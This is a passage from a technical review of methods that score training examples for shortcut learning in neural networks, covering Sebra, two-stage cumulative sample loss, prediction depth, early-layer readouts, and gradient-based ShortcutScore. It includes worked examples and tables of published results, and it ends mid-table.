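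Kappiyath and colleagues explain their method, Sebra, with pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows are on grassland in daylight, and most of the camels are in the desert at night, so the dataset has two shortcuts, background and lighting. A network learns the background first, which lowers its loss on cows on grassland and camels in the desert. Sebra then drops these pictures. Lighting is the easiest feature that still works on most of the remaining pictures, so the network learns it next. After Sebra drops the pictures that lighting classifies correctly, the network has to learn to recognise the animals. Sebra therefore ranks a cow on grassland in daylight early, a cow in the desert in daylight later, and a cow in the desert at night last.

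This account omits a side effect of the first removal. Every remaining cow is in the desert and every remaining camel is on grassland, so the background again predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse. If the network learned this reversed rule, it would learn the daylight and night desert cows at the same time, and the ranking would not separate them.

That does not seem to have happened on UrbanCars. Kappiyath and colleagues took validation images where neither shortcut predicts the label and measured how often the network's predictions matched the scene, the object beside the car, and the car itself. Under standard training, the matches with the object and the car rose together, but under Sebra they peaked at different times, so the network did learn the object separately from the car.

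Kappiyath and colleagues define an example's spuriosity as the fraction of the dataset's shortcut features that it contains. This definition makes sense only if one counts just the features that point to the example's own class. A cow on grassland in daylight then has a spuriosity of 1, a cow in the desert at night has 0, and a cow with one of the two shortcuts has 0.5. Read literally, the definition counts all four features (grassland, daylight, desert and night) and gives the first two pictures the same value, since each contains two of them.

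Sebra infers how many shortcuts an example contains from how hard it is to learn, assuming that harder examples contain fewer shortcuts.

### How Sebra computes the ranking

Each example $i$ has a variable $v_i$, which is 1 while the example is in the training set and 0 after Sebra removes it, and a weight $u_i$ between 0 and 1. Writing $\ell_i$ for the example's loss, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $t$ for the epoch, the objective is

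$$\min_{\theta,\,u}\ \max_{v}\ \sum_i v_i^{t-1}\Big\{v_i^{t}u_i\ell_i-\lambda v_i^{t}+\beta\,(u_i\ln u_i-u_i)\Big\}.$$

Each epoch begins with a selection step that maximises over $v$, keeping an example if its weighted loss $u_i\ell_i$ is at least $\lambda$. Kappiyath and colleagues turn this into a threshold on $p$, the model's probability for the true label. On UrbanCars, they remove an example once $p$ exceeds 0.75. The factor $v_i^{t-1}$ ensures a removed example never returns.

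The weighted loss is small when $p$ is close to 1, but also when $p$ is close to 0, where the weight almost vanishes. Applied strictly, the objective would therefore remove examples at both ends. With the UrbanCars settings, it would drop examples with $p$ below about 0.035, which are likely to include the most strongly conflicting ones. Kappiyath and colleagues avoid this by using only the upper threshold.

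Next comes upweighting. Minimising over $u$ gives

$$u_i = p^{1/\beta},$$

so easier examples get more weight, which helps the network finish learning the current shortcut before moving on.

The generalised cross-entropy in Nam and colleagues' LfF multiplies the gradient by this same factor, with $q = 1/\beta$. Unlike that loss, Sebra also removes learned examples.

Finally, Sebra appends the examples it removed in this epoch to the ranking, those with the highest weights first. Examples the network never learns go at the end.

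Theorem 1 in *Sebra* concerns the last term of the objective, the penalty $\beta(u\ln u-u)$. Without this penalty, setting every weight to zero would be the easiest way to minimise the loss. With it, the best weight is $p^{1/\beta}$. At this weight, $u_i\ell_i+\beta(u_i\ln u_i-u_i)$ equals $-\beta u_i$, which varies with the loss, although Kappiyath and colleagues present the result as a conservation law in which the sum stays constant. The theorem justifies the form of the penalty, given the assumption that hard examples have fewer shortcuts, but provides no evidence for that assumption.

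### Testing the assumption and the ranking

The evidence for the assumption is a pair of loss curves from a network that Kappiyath and colleagues trained in the standard way on UrbanCars, one for images with the shortcuts and one for images without them. The loss fell quickly on images with the shortcuts and much more slowly on the others. This confirms that the two groups differ on average, which Nam and colleagues had already shown on Colored MNIST. But a ranking also orders examples within each group, and the curves don't show whether the harder images within a group have weaker shortcuts.

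Kappiyath and colleagues tested the ranking itself by comparing it with a reference order based on known shortcut labels. For UrbanCars, the reference order puts images with both shortcuts first, then those with only the stronger one, then those with only the weaker one, then those with neither. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two orders agree on every pair of examples, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They did the same for a version of CelebA in which the label is whether the person is smiling and the shortcuts are age and gender.

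BAR is a set of photographs of six actions that mostly occur in typical places, such as climbing on rock walls. It has no shortcut labels, so one model was trained on the highest-ranked images and another on the lowest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the model trained on the lowest-ranked images should do better on test images without the shortcut. The last column gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points.

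| Ranking | UrbanCars (tau) | CelebA (tau) | BAR (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Epoch learned in standard training | 0.12 | 0.14 | 4.55 |
| Shortcut features identified with human help | 0.40 | 0.38 | 28.88 |
| Sebra | 0.85 | 0.69 | 32.32 |

The gap between Sebra and the human-assisted ranking of Moayeri and colleagues may be partly an artefact of the version of tau that Kappiyath and colleagues used, which penalises a ranking for separating examples that are tied in the reference order. If each shortcut is present in 95% of the images, independently of the other, about 82% of all pairs are tied. A ranking that gives every image its own place could then score at most 0.43, even if it never put a pair in the wrong order. Sebra can exceed this limit if images removed in the same epoch count as tied. The BAR comparison does not have this problem, and the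 two methods differ much less there.

The comparison with standard training is more informative, because both rankings use the epoch in which an example passes a threshold. On UrbanCars, adding the removal step alone raised tau from 0.12 to 0.79, and adding the weights raised it to 0.85. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the removal step, which keeps learned examples from interfering with the rest. Tau fell almost linearly as $\beta$ increased. Kappiyath and colleagues recommend values between 0 and 1, although the settings they list are 1.25 and 1.42.

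### A ranking compared with a yes/no split

JTT divides examples into two kinds, while Sebra's ranking can also place a cow with one misleading shortcut between a cow with none and a cow with two. Kappiyath and colleagues use the ranking to train a new model with a contrastive loss, which pulls the internal representations of some pairs of examples together and pushes others apart. The loss pushes apart two cows with the same rank because they probably share the same shortcuts. It pulls a cow and a later-ranked cow together because they probably share only the animal.

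The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on UrbanCars and CelebA, and accuracy (%) on BAR's test set, which contains only shortcut-conflicting images.

| Training | UrbanCars | CelebA (smiling) | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 33.2 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| LfF | 35.6 | 35.5 | 68.3 |
| JTT | 33.3 | 38.7 | 68.1 |
| Sebra | 73.8 | 65.3 | 75.4 |
| Group DRO (true group labels) | 75.7 | 37.9 | not reported |

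These gains came with a drop in accuracy on data distributed like the training set, from 97.6% to 92.5% on UrbanCars and from 96.4% to 88.6% on CelebA. On CelebA, the loss of accuracy when gender was misleading shrank from 22.7 points to 2.2, but the loss when age was misleading grew from 2.0 points to 6.9.

The improvement was smaller on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Adding a watermark to the test images reduced accuracy by 26.6 points after standard training, 15.7 after JTT and 14.8 after Sebra. Sebra's accuracy on ordinary test images was 74.9%, compared with 76.1% for standard training. Some of the earliest images in its ranking showed cartons with watermarks and sharks in the deep sea, the kind of pattern an audit is meant to find.

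It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the ranking. Kappiyath and colleagues don't report what the contrastive training achieves with a yes/no split. They also don't compare Sebra with SPARE, which only assigns examples to clusters and reached 76.9% on UrbanCars in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The figures for Sebra and SPARE come from different experiments, but they give no reason to think that good worst-group accuracy requires a fine ranking.

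### A network for the shortcut and a network for the rest

A ranking still gives each example a single position, which can't distinguish the effect of its shortcut from that of its core feature. Fazla and Hashemi give each example two scores. Like LfF, their method uses two networks, but trains them one after the other.

The shortcut network trains for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, which is 30 on Waterbirds. After each epoch, every example gets a new weight,

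$$w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right).$$

An example with a tenth of the median loss has a weight of 0.90, and one with five times the median loss has a weight of 0.007. The network therefore trains mostly on low-loss examples, which early in training are those with a helpful shortcut.

Fazla and Hashemi then freeze the shortcut network and train the core network on a corrected loss,

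$$\ell\big(y,\ f_c(x)+\log f_s(x)\big),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the core network's list of logits and $f_s(x)$ is the shortcut network's list of probabilities. Suppose the shortcut network uses only the background and gives a gull over the ocean a 95% probability of being a waterbird. Before the core network has learned anything, the corrected prediction is also 95%, so the remaining error is only 0.05. For a gull in the forest, the corrected prediction is 5% and the error is 0.95.

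If 95% of the images are aligned, these errors balance. Aligned images pull the core network towards using the background with a total strength of $0.95\times0.05$, and conflicting images pull it away with $0.05\times0.95$. Both kinds pull it towards using the bird, so it initially learns only the bird.

The two pulls balance only if the shortcut network's confidence equals the background's reliability. If its confidence were 99%, the pulls would be 0.0095 and 0.0495, and the core network would start to learn the reversed rule, that water means landbird. This is a real possibility because giving easy examples extra weight tends to make the shortcut network overconfident.

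The two scores are the average losses over training:

$$\text{TCSL}_s(x)=\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s}\ell\big(y,f_s^{t}(x)\big),\qquad \text{TCSL}_c(x)=\frac{1}{T_c}\sum_{t=1}^{T_c}\ell\big(y,f_c^{t}(x)\big).$$

TCSL stands for two-stage cumulative sample loss, and $T_s$ and $T_c$ are the numbers of epochs for the two networks. $\text{TCSL}_c$ uses the core network's own output, without the correction. If the separation works, a sharp picture of a gull in the forest has a high $\text{TCSL}_s$ and a low $\text{TCSL}_c$, while a blurred picture of a gull over the ocean has a low $\text{TCSL}_s$ and a high $\text{TCSL}_c$.

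*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) introduced cumulative sample loss for a single network as a substitute for the memorisation score that takes less compute. The memorisation score measures an example's influence on its own prediction, which is how much more likely a network is to classify the example correctly if it was trained on it. Computing the score exactly requires retraining without the example. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* has since introduced a gradient-based substitute that is about ten times as fast to compute as cumulative sample loss.

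### How well the two scores separate

To show why one score is not enough, Fazla and Hashemi computed EL2N for two Waterbirds images, using one network trained on the full pictures and another trained without the backgrounds. Removing the background changed the scores considerably. When the background was included, a common-looking bird could get a higher difficulty score than an unusual one because of where it appeared. Two images only illustrate the problem, but across the dataset, EL2N and $\text{TCSL}_s$ were also both higher for conflicting images, while $\text{TCSL}_c$ was similar in every group.

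For a more direct test, Fazla and Hashemi computed each image's cumulative loss in networks trained only on birds or only on backgrounds, and compared it with the two-stage scores. $\text{TCSL}_s$ had a cosine similarity of 0.823 with the background-only scores and 0.568 with the bird-only scores. When the shortcut network was trained with generalised cross-entropy instead, the best values were 0.769 and 0.637, so weighting easy examples separated the two features better than generalised cross-entropy did.

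Even unrelated scores would have a positive cosine similarity, as with the explanations that Du and colleagues compared. It would be about 0.5 if the losses were independent and exponentially distributed, so the value of 0.568 could mean that the shortcut network learned little about the birds or that it learned a moderate amount. A correlation coefficient, which subtracts the average first, would have been easier to interpret. The same problem affects the strongest result for $\text{TCSL}_c$, a similarity of 0.918 with the bird-only scores among the 100 images where $\text{TCSL}_c$ was highest. Images chosen for their high scores have similar values, which raises the cosine further.

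### Training on a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi use the two scores to choose a small training set. They first divide the images into two clusters by their loss curves in the shortcut network. The cluster with the higher losses should contain mostly conflicting images, so they select from it first, then fill the remaining places from the other cluster using $\text{TCSL}_c$. When selecting less than 40% of the data, they usually sort this second cluster into 50 bins by $\text{TCSL}_c$ and draw evenly from them. For larger selections, they take the images with the lowest $\text{TCSL}_c$ to leave out those that combine an easy shortcut with a hard core feature.

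The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) after standard training with classes weighted equally. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, with the indoor or outdoor setting as the shortcut. UrbanCars-B has only the background shortcut, and this version of Colored MNIST has ten classes.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 81.15 | 56.61 | 73.15 | 66.00 |
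| Random tenth | 62.15 | 1.82 | 65.97 | 51.07 |
| Tenth with the highest EL2N | 88.13 | 52.67 | 35.19 | 28.53 |
| Tenth chosen by the two-stage scores | 91.91 | 83.37 | 79.40 | 84.27 |

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 10.76 points, slightly less than the 11.33% stated in Fazla and Hashemi's introduction. Average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%. The smaller dataset did not shorten the final training, because they trained for ten times as many epochs to keep the number of steps the same. The same selected images also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by between 8 and 16 points for three other network designs.

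Much of the gain on Waterbirds probably comes from balancing the groups. The training set has 240 conflicting images, so a selection of a tenth of the set (479 images) that included all of them would be half conflicting, and the background would hardly predict the label. Choosing the images with the highest EL2N also does well on Waterbirds but does badly on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, which fits the argument that a single difficulty score mixes two kinds of hard example.

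To find out what $\text{TCSL}_c$ contributes, Fazla and Hashemi replaced the clusters with the true group labels. They selected the conflicting images first and filled the remaining places either by $\text{TCSL}_c$ or at random. Each selection contained a tenth of the data, or a fifth on MetaShift.

| How the aligned images were chosen | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
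| By $\text{TCSL}_c$ | 92.06 | 88.26 | 85.42 | 85.20 |
| At random | 92.67 | 71.68 | 80.79 | 84.00 |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, where conflicting images make up half of the selected images, the choice of aligned images made almost no difference, so a yes/no split was enough. On Colored MNIST, where conflicting images make up only about 5%, choosing aligned images with easy digits helped a lot, although results from random selection varied widely between runs. The result on MetaShift was similar but less certain. Grading the core feature therefore seems to matter most when there are too few conflicting examples to balance the data.

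### What each method takes for granted

Sebra's assumption fails when core features differ in difficulty. For example, a network may take longer to become confident about a blurred cow on grassland at dusk than about a sharp, typical cow in the desert in daylight. Sebra would then rank the blurred cow as less spurious, although its background is the stronger shortcut. Removing learned examples reduces their interference with the others, but it doesn't show why an example was slow to learn. Kappiyath and colleagues report that mislabelled images end up last in the ranking, and suggest using Sebra to find them. They also note that with imbalanced classes, removing examples can worsen the imbalance until learning collapses.

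The two-stage method accounts for differences in core difficulty only if the shortcut network has learned only the shortcut. For example, the shortcut network might also recognise gulls by their shape, and use both the shape and the ocean background to give a gull a 99% probability of being a waterbird. The correction then leaves the core network almost no error from which to learn that shape. The core network's own loss on the gull may stay high, and $\text{TCSL}_c$ would mark an easily recognisable bird as difficult.

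On Waterbirds, the shortcut network has ample time to learn about birds. It trains for 30 epochs, or about 1,100 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The number of steps multiplied by the learning rate is roughly 0.11, which is about 15 times the value for the network that SPARE uses for its clusters and more than twice the value for JTT's first network. Giving easy examples more weight counteracts this, but it favours any easy example, including one whose bird is easy to recognise.

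Fazla and Hashemi found that the exact stopping point mattered little. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 91.9% and 92.3% whether they trained the shortcut network for a twelfth, a tenth or an eighth of the usual number of epochs. They chose the stopping point without group labels, whereas Kappiyath and colleagues tuned Sebra on validation images with shortcut labels for UrbanCars and CelebA. But stable accuracy is weak evidence that the scores of individual images are stable, as the test with swapped images in JTT showed.

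Both methods also score examples using a different network from the one being examined. Sebra's ranking comes from a network whose training set shrinks as it learns, and $\text{TCSL}_s$ comes from a network trained to exaggerate the shortcut. An example can have a strong shortcut by either measure even if a network with standard training classifies it by its core feature. The scores are therefore better suited to finding shortcuts in a dataset than to measuring how much a particular model relies on them.

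## Scores read from layers and gradients

A shortcut score can also be computed from the intermediate layers of the network being examined, or from the gradients that update its weights. When layers are used, a shortcut can be "early" because it appears in the first epochs of training or because it appears in the layers closest to the input. Some methods assume that a shortcut that is early in one sense is also early in the other, which is only partly true.

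### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure how many layers a network needs to reach its prediction. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation. They add nearest-neighbour classifiers at the input, after selected layers and at the output. Each one finds the 30 training images with the most similar representations and predicts their most common label. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer whose classifier, along with all later ones, agrees with the network's final prediction.

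The table shows an invented example with five neighbours instead of 30. The numbers are how many of the five are waterbirds.

| Image | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Network predicts | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the ocean | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Waterbird | 1 |
| Gull in the forest, end of training | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Waterbird | 3 |
| Gull in the forest, after one epoch | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Landbird | 1 |

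At the end of training, the input classifier gives the right answer for the gull in the forest, but this doesn't count because layers 1 and 2 disagree. After one epoch, the network gets the same gull wrong, yet its depth is 1, like that of the gull over the ocean, because depth depends on the predicted label and not the true one. Both aligned and conflicting examples can therefore have a low depth early in training. Once the network has fitted every label, one would expect conflicting examples to be deeper.

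Baldock and colleagues also compared each CIFAR-10 image's depth in networks trained on it with its depth in networks not trained on it. Birds flying against a blue background had a low depth when held out, because the networks quickly classified them as airplanes, and a high depth when they were in the training set. If blue sky is a shortcut for "airplane", examples that conflict with the shortcut should show this pattern, but mislabelled images show it too.

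### Watching depth during training

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) applied prediction depth to partly trained networks. After each epoch, they plotted a histogram of the training images' depths and looked for a peak in the first layers. In two-class tasks, they left an image's depth undefined if the neighbours' vote was close to even at any of the last three layers.

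The researchers first added a shortcut to KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, in the form of a white patch whose position indicated the class. The average prediction depth in a VGG16 network fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with the patch classified about 8% of the original characters correctly, compared with about 98% for one trained without it.

In a more realistic test, the 121-layer network DenseNet-121 was trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The shortcut was the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. After one epoch, the histogram had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed afterwards, while images with undefined depth gradually joined the peak at layer 88. Heat maps for the early layers highlighted chest drains and irrelevant marks on the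 images.

The network relied on the drains. AUC measures how well it separates sick from healthy patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its AUC was 0.94 when the sick patients had a drain and 0.74 when they did not. With the same healthy patients in both comparisons, the average depth was 53.4 with drains and 75.3 without. This is the closest Murali and colleagues come to comparing aligned examples with conflicting ones, although pneumothorax may also be harder to see in patients who have not yet received a drain.

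Early peaks also appeared by the second epoch on other data, including two X-ray collections in which most sick patients came from different sources than most healthy ones. On photographs of cows on grass and birds on water, a ResNet-18 had a peak at layer 1 and was 59.9% accurate when the backgrounds were swapped. After training on balanced backgrounds, the histogram shifted towards later layers, and accuracy on a test set with mixed backgrounds was 80.2%. Murali and colleagues claim that the signal holds regardless of architecture, but confirming this would require comparing the same examples across networks.

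An early peak shows only that many images are easy for the network, which can happen without a shortcut. MNIST digits, for example, have an average depth of only 2.2 with no planted shortcut. The peaks in the X-ray data are suspicious because the diagnosis is hard even for radiologists. Interpreting a peak therefore requires knowing how difficult the task should be and then inspecting the heat maps. The histograms also describe whole datasets, and Murali and colleagues did not check whether an individual image's depth predicts how strongly the network relies on the shortcut in that image.

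### Are only easier features harmful?

Murali and colleagues argue that a shortcut harms generalisation only if it is easier for the network to learn than the core feature. They call a shortcut harmful to a model if breaking its link with the label would make the training task harder for that model. In a workshop paper, *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, they use "shortcut" only for these easier features.

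To test the claim, they stacked two pictures, with the shortcut on top and the core feature below. Both predicted the label perfectly in training. The table gives a ResNet-18's test accuracy with the top picture blanked out. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Shortcut (average depth) | Core feature (average depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
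| MNIST digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.50% |
| Japanese characters with patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network clearly relies more on the easier feature when the difference in depth is large. In the last row, where the depths differ by only 1.1, accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs.

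The relative ease of learning two features predicts which one dominates, but probably not whether the other has any effect, so the results don't show that a harder shortcut is harmless. Blanking out a picture removes its support for the right answer. A conflicting picture would also add evidence for the wrong answer, so testing with one might reveal some reliance on the photographs. Qiu and colleagues found that even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature delayed learning of that feature.

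### Confident errors at an early layer

In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) attach a small classifier, called an early readout, to one of the network's first layers and look for examples that it misclassifies with high confidence. They use the readouts to improve distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher.

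Tiwari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds for one epoch, then fitted a linear classifier to each layer's representation. The classifiers on early layers got nearly all the conflicting images wrong, while the classifier on the final layer got far fewer wrong. Using the network's own output errors to find conflicting images would therefore have missed many of them, even after only one epoch.

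The early-layer readout raises many false alarms, since only 10–20% of the images it flagged were conflicting. If it flagged all 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds, it flagged between 1,200 and 2,400 of the 4,795 training images in total. JTT flagged only 258 images, of which 118 (46%) were conflicting, but it missed about half of the conflicting images. A classifier that relied only on the background, and recognised it perfectly, would misclassify only the 240 conflicting images, so most early-layer errors must have another cause, such as the layer's limited ability to recognise either birds or backgrounds.

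To reduce the effect of false alarms, Tiwari and colleagues use the confidence margin $m$, the difference between the readout's two highest class probabilities. Errors on conflicting images had larger margins than other errors. An example that the readout gets right has a weight of 1 in the distillation loss, and one that it gets wrong has a weight of

$$w = e^{\beta m^{\alpha}}.$$

With the Waterbirds settings, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 4$, an error with a margin of 0.1 gets a weight of about 35 and one with a margin of 0.9 gets about 53. In practice, the score therefore mostly separates misclassified examples from correctly classified ones, with little grading among the errors. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 spreads the two weights much further apart, to about 4 and 44, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed, from 90.3% to 89.5%.

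The average weights were 39 and 49 in the two conflicting groups, compared with 3.2 and 10.6 in the aligned groups. Multiplying these averages by the group sizes shows that conflicting images, which make up 5% of the data, receive about 31% of the total weight.

With these weights, the student's worst-group accuracy was 89.8% on Waterbirds and 89.6% on CelebA, compared with 84.9% and 84.4% for ordinary distillation from the same teacher. Only this gain of about five points can be attributed to the readouts. The procedure still depends on group labels, which were used to train the teacher and are needed in the validation data for choosing the settings.

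Tiwari and colleagues retrain the readout and update the weights after every epoch, so they use a layer early in the network but read it throughout training.

### Where in the network shortcuts arise

A readout from the first layers would be a natural way to detect shortcuts if they were concentrated there. To test where shortcuts arise, Tsoy and Konstantinov (*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, 2025) divided networks into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean data and the rest on data with a shortcut. They trained the networks in parallel on matching batches, so that only the presence of the shortcut differed.

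They measure two quantities, both using the error rate on clean test images. Write $\text{err}(a, b)$ for the error of a network whose first blocks trained on data $a$ and whose remaining blocks trained on data $b$. Then

$$\text{encoding} = \text{err}(\text{shortcut}, \text{shortcut}) - \text{err}(\text{clean}, \text{shortcut}),$$

$$\text{forgetting} = \text{err}(\text{shortcut}, \text{clean}) - \text{err}(\text{clean}, \text{clean}).$$

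Encoding is the error that disappears if the first blocks are trained without the shortcut. Forgetting is the error that remains when the later blocks train on clean data, because the first blocks no longer supply the core feature. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after training with a strong background shortcut. The first three blocks accounted for 37% of this difference by the encoding measure, so training them without the shortcut would lower the error to about 12.2%.

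The table shows how much each block of the pretrained ResNet-18 added to encoding, as a percentage of the total increase in error. Negative values mean that training the block on clean data made the error slightly worse.

| Shortcut | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Background on Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
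| Gender on CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mainly encode shortcuts while deep layers mainly forget core features. Encoding does come before forgetting, and 67% to 88% of the forgetting arises in the last layer. But most of the encoding in this network happens in stages 3 and 4, which are not shallow. The pattern also depends on the network and the shortcut. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, the first three blocks accounted for 81% of the watermark encoding. For CelebA's gender shortcut, the fifth of the six blocks accounted for 59% to 65% in all four pretrained networks. No single block explained the whole effect in any experiment.

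The study therefore gives early readouts only partial support. The best position for the readout on CelebA was after stage 1, where, by Tsoy and Konstantinov's measure, almost none of the gender shortcut arises. Both results can hold because a pretrained early layer may already encode colours and textures that correlate with gender, and a readout can use them even if training on CelebA hardly changes that layer. An early readout is useful as a deliberately weak classifier, much like Utama and colleagues' small-sample model, but its errors don't show that the network's own shortcut is in the same layer.

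### Early in training and early in the network

The best evidence that prediction depth is linked to when a network settles on a prediction during training comes from Baldock and colleagues, who trained 250 VGG16 networks on each of four datasets. On average, images with a lower prediction depth reached their final prediction earlier in training. The researchers also gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. During training, the network first classified these images by their original labels and only later learned the random ones. Similarly, the nearest-neighbour classifiers predicted the original labels in early layers and the random ones in later layers.

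Other work finds that layers often converge in order from input to output. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that shallow layers often converge faster because their part of the optimisation problem is smoother. However, *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that explanations for this order conflict. Shallow layers may stop changing because they have reached a good solution, or because hardly any gradient reaches them.

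These are average tendencies, and CelebA is probably an exception. Yang and colleagues could separate the gender groups within one or two epochs of training a pretrained network, but Tsoy and Konstantinov found that most of that shortcut is encoded near the end of the network. Pretraining may explain this, because it lets even a late layer connect gender to hair colour in a few steps. Early layers and early checkpoints are therefore not reliable substitutes for each other.

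### Comparing gradients with a validation set

Gradients can indicate whether training on an example helps the model elsewhere. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way in ShortcutScore, which is designed for language models that write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. The score combines two signals for each training example $s$.

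One score is the gradient alignment $A(s)$, the cosine similarity between the gradient $g_s$ of the example's loss and the gradient $g_V$ of the average loss on a validation set. Du and colleagues applied cosine similarity to explanations.

Unlike EL2N, $A$ has a sign. A small training step on the example lowers the validation loss if $A$ is positive and raises it if $A$ is negative. $A$ therefore measures influence, at least for a single step, rather than presence or reliance.

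The other signal is the share of the gradient that comes from the answer. A language model has a separate loss $\ell_t$ for each token, roughly a word or part of a word, and

$$R(s) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \lVert \nabla \ell_t \rVert}{\sum_{t \in \text{answer and steps}} \lVert \nabla \ell_t \rVert}.$$

Cao and colleagues take a high $R$ as a sign that the model is learning the answer without the reasoning. But $R$ also depends on the length of the reasoning. If every token has an equally large gradient, $R$ is 0.1 for a two-token answer after 18 tokens of reasoning, and 0.5 after two. For an example without written reasoning, $R$ is always 1.

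The score adds the amounts by which the two signals pass their thresholds:

$$S(s) = \alpha \max(0,\ \tau_A - A(s)) + \beta \max(0,\ R(s) - \tau_R).$$

In the experiments, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $\tau_A = 0.3$ and $\tau_R = 0.5$. An example with $A = -0.1$ and $R = 0.8$ has a score of $S = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$. Its weight in training is $e^{-3S}$, or about 0.12.

The training method, SART (shortcut-aware reasoning training), also edits the gradients. If $A$ is below 0.3, it removes the part of $g_s$ that lies along $g_V$. This makes sense when $A$ is negative, because that part would raise the validation loss. But when $A$ is between 0 and 0.3, SART removes a part that would lower the loss. If $R$ is above 0.5, SART also halves the gradient from the answer tokens.

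SART computes the scores throughout the run, which lasts 40 epochs in the experiments, and updates the validation gradient every five steps, so ShortcutScore is not an early-training score. It also needs validation examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the answer. If the validation set had the same shortcut as the training set, learning the shortcut would lower the validation loss, and the training examples that teach it would look well aligned with the validation gradient.

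Cao and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic tasks, using a very small language model with 3.2 million parameters. In one task, the model decides whether $a + b$ is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether $a$ is at least 5. Of the 2,000 training examples, 70% follow the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule. All 500 validation examples follow the true rule. The method needs no group labels for the training data, but building such a validation set requires knowing a good deal about the shortcut.

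If "follow the shortcut rule" means that this rule sets the label, some examples are mislabelled. The pair $a = 6$, $b = 1$ would be labelled "yes" although the sum is 7. A gradient that conflicts with the validation set would then reveal a wrong label, and detecting wrong labels is easier than finding correctly labelled examples that encourage a shortcut.

The score correlated with the true shortcut rate at $r = 0.67$. The researchers measured detection with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. ShortcutScore reached 0.64, while data filtering, which removes examples that the model predicts with more than 90% confidence after a warm-up period, reached 0.69. Confidence early in training therefore identified shortcut examples slightly better than gradients did on these tasks. Both results look weak if the examples to detect are the 70% that follow the shortcut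 rule, since flagging every example would give an F1 of about 0.82.

SART nevertheless raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 92.5%, and accuracy on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer from 19.4% to 87.9%. Reweighting alone had a better detection F1 (0.85) but reached only 40.1% on those cases, so better detection can't explain the gain. Some of it may come from the 500 clean examples, whose gradient guides every update. None of the reported baselines trains directly on those examples, which would be the obvious comparison.

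## When the scores mistake something else for a shortcut

A network may learn an example early because of a shortcut or because the core feature is easy. It may learn an example late because of a misleading shortcut, a hard core feature or a wrong label. Most scores based on early training cannot tell these causes apart. They are fairly good at identifying examples that conflict with the shortcut when the shortcut is strong and the labels are clean, but much worse otherwise.

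### Different causes, same score

The additive model that Yang and colleagues used to explain early learning also shows how the confusions arise. Suppose the output for the labelled class is the bird's contribution plus the background's, and the logistic function turns it into the probability $p$. All six images below have the label "waterbird". The contributions for the ordinary gulls come from the earlier example, and the other numbers are invented.

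| Image | Bird | Background | Output | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gull over the ocean | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Large, sharp gull against a plain wall | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Gull that resembles a landbird, over the ocean | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary gull in the forest | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Rare waterbird against a plain wall | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Sparrow in the forest, mislabelled | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0.20 |

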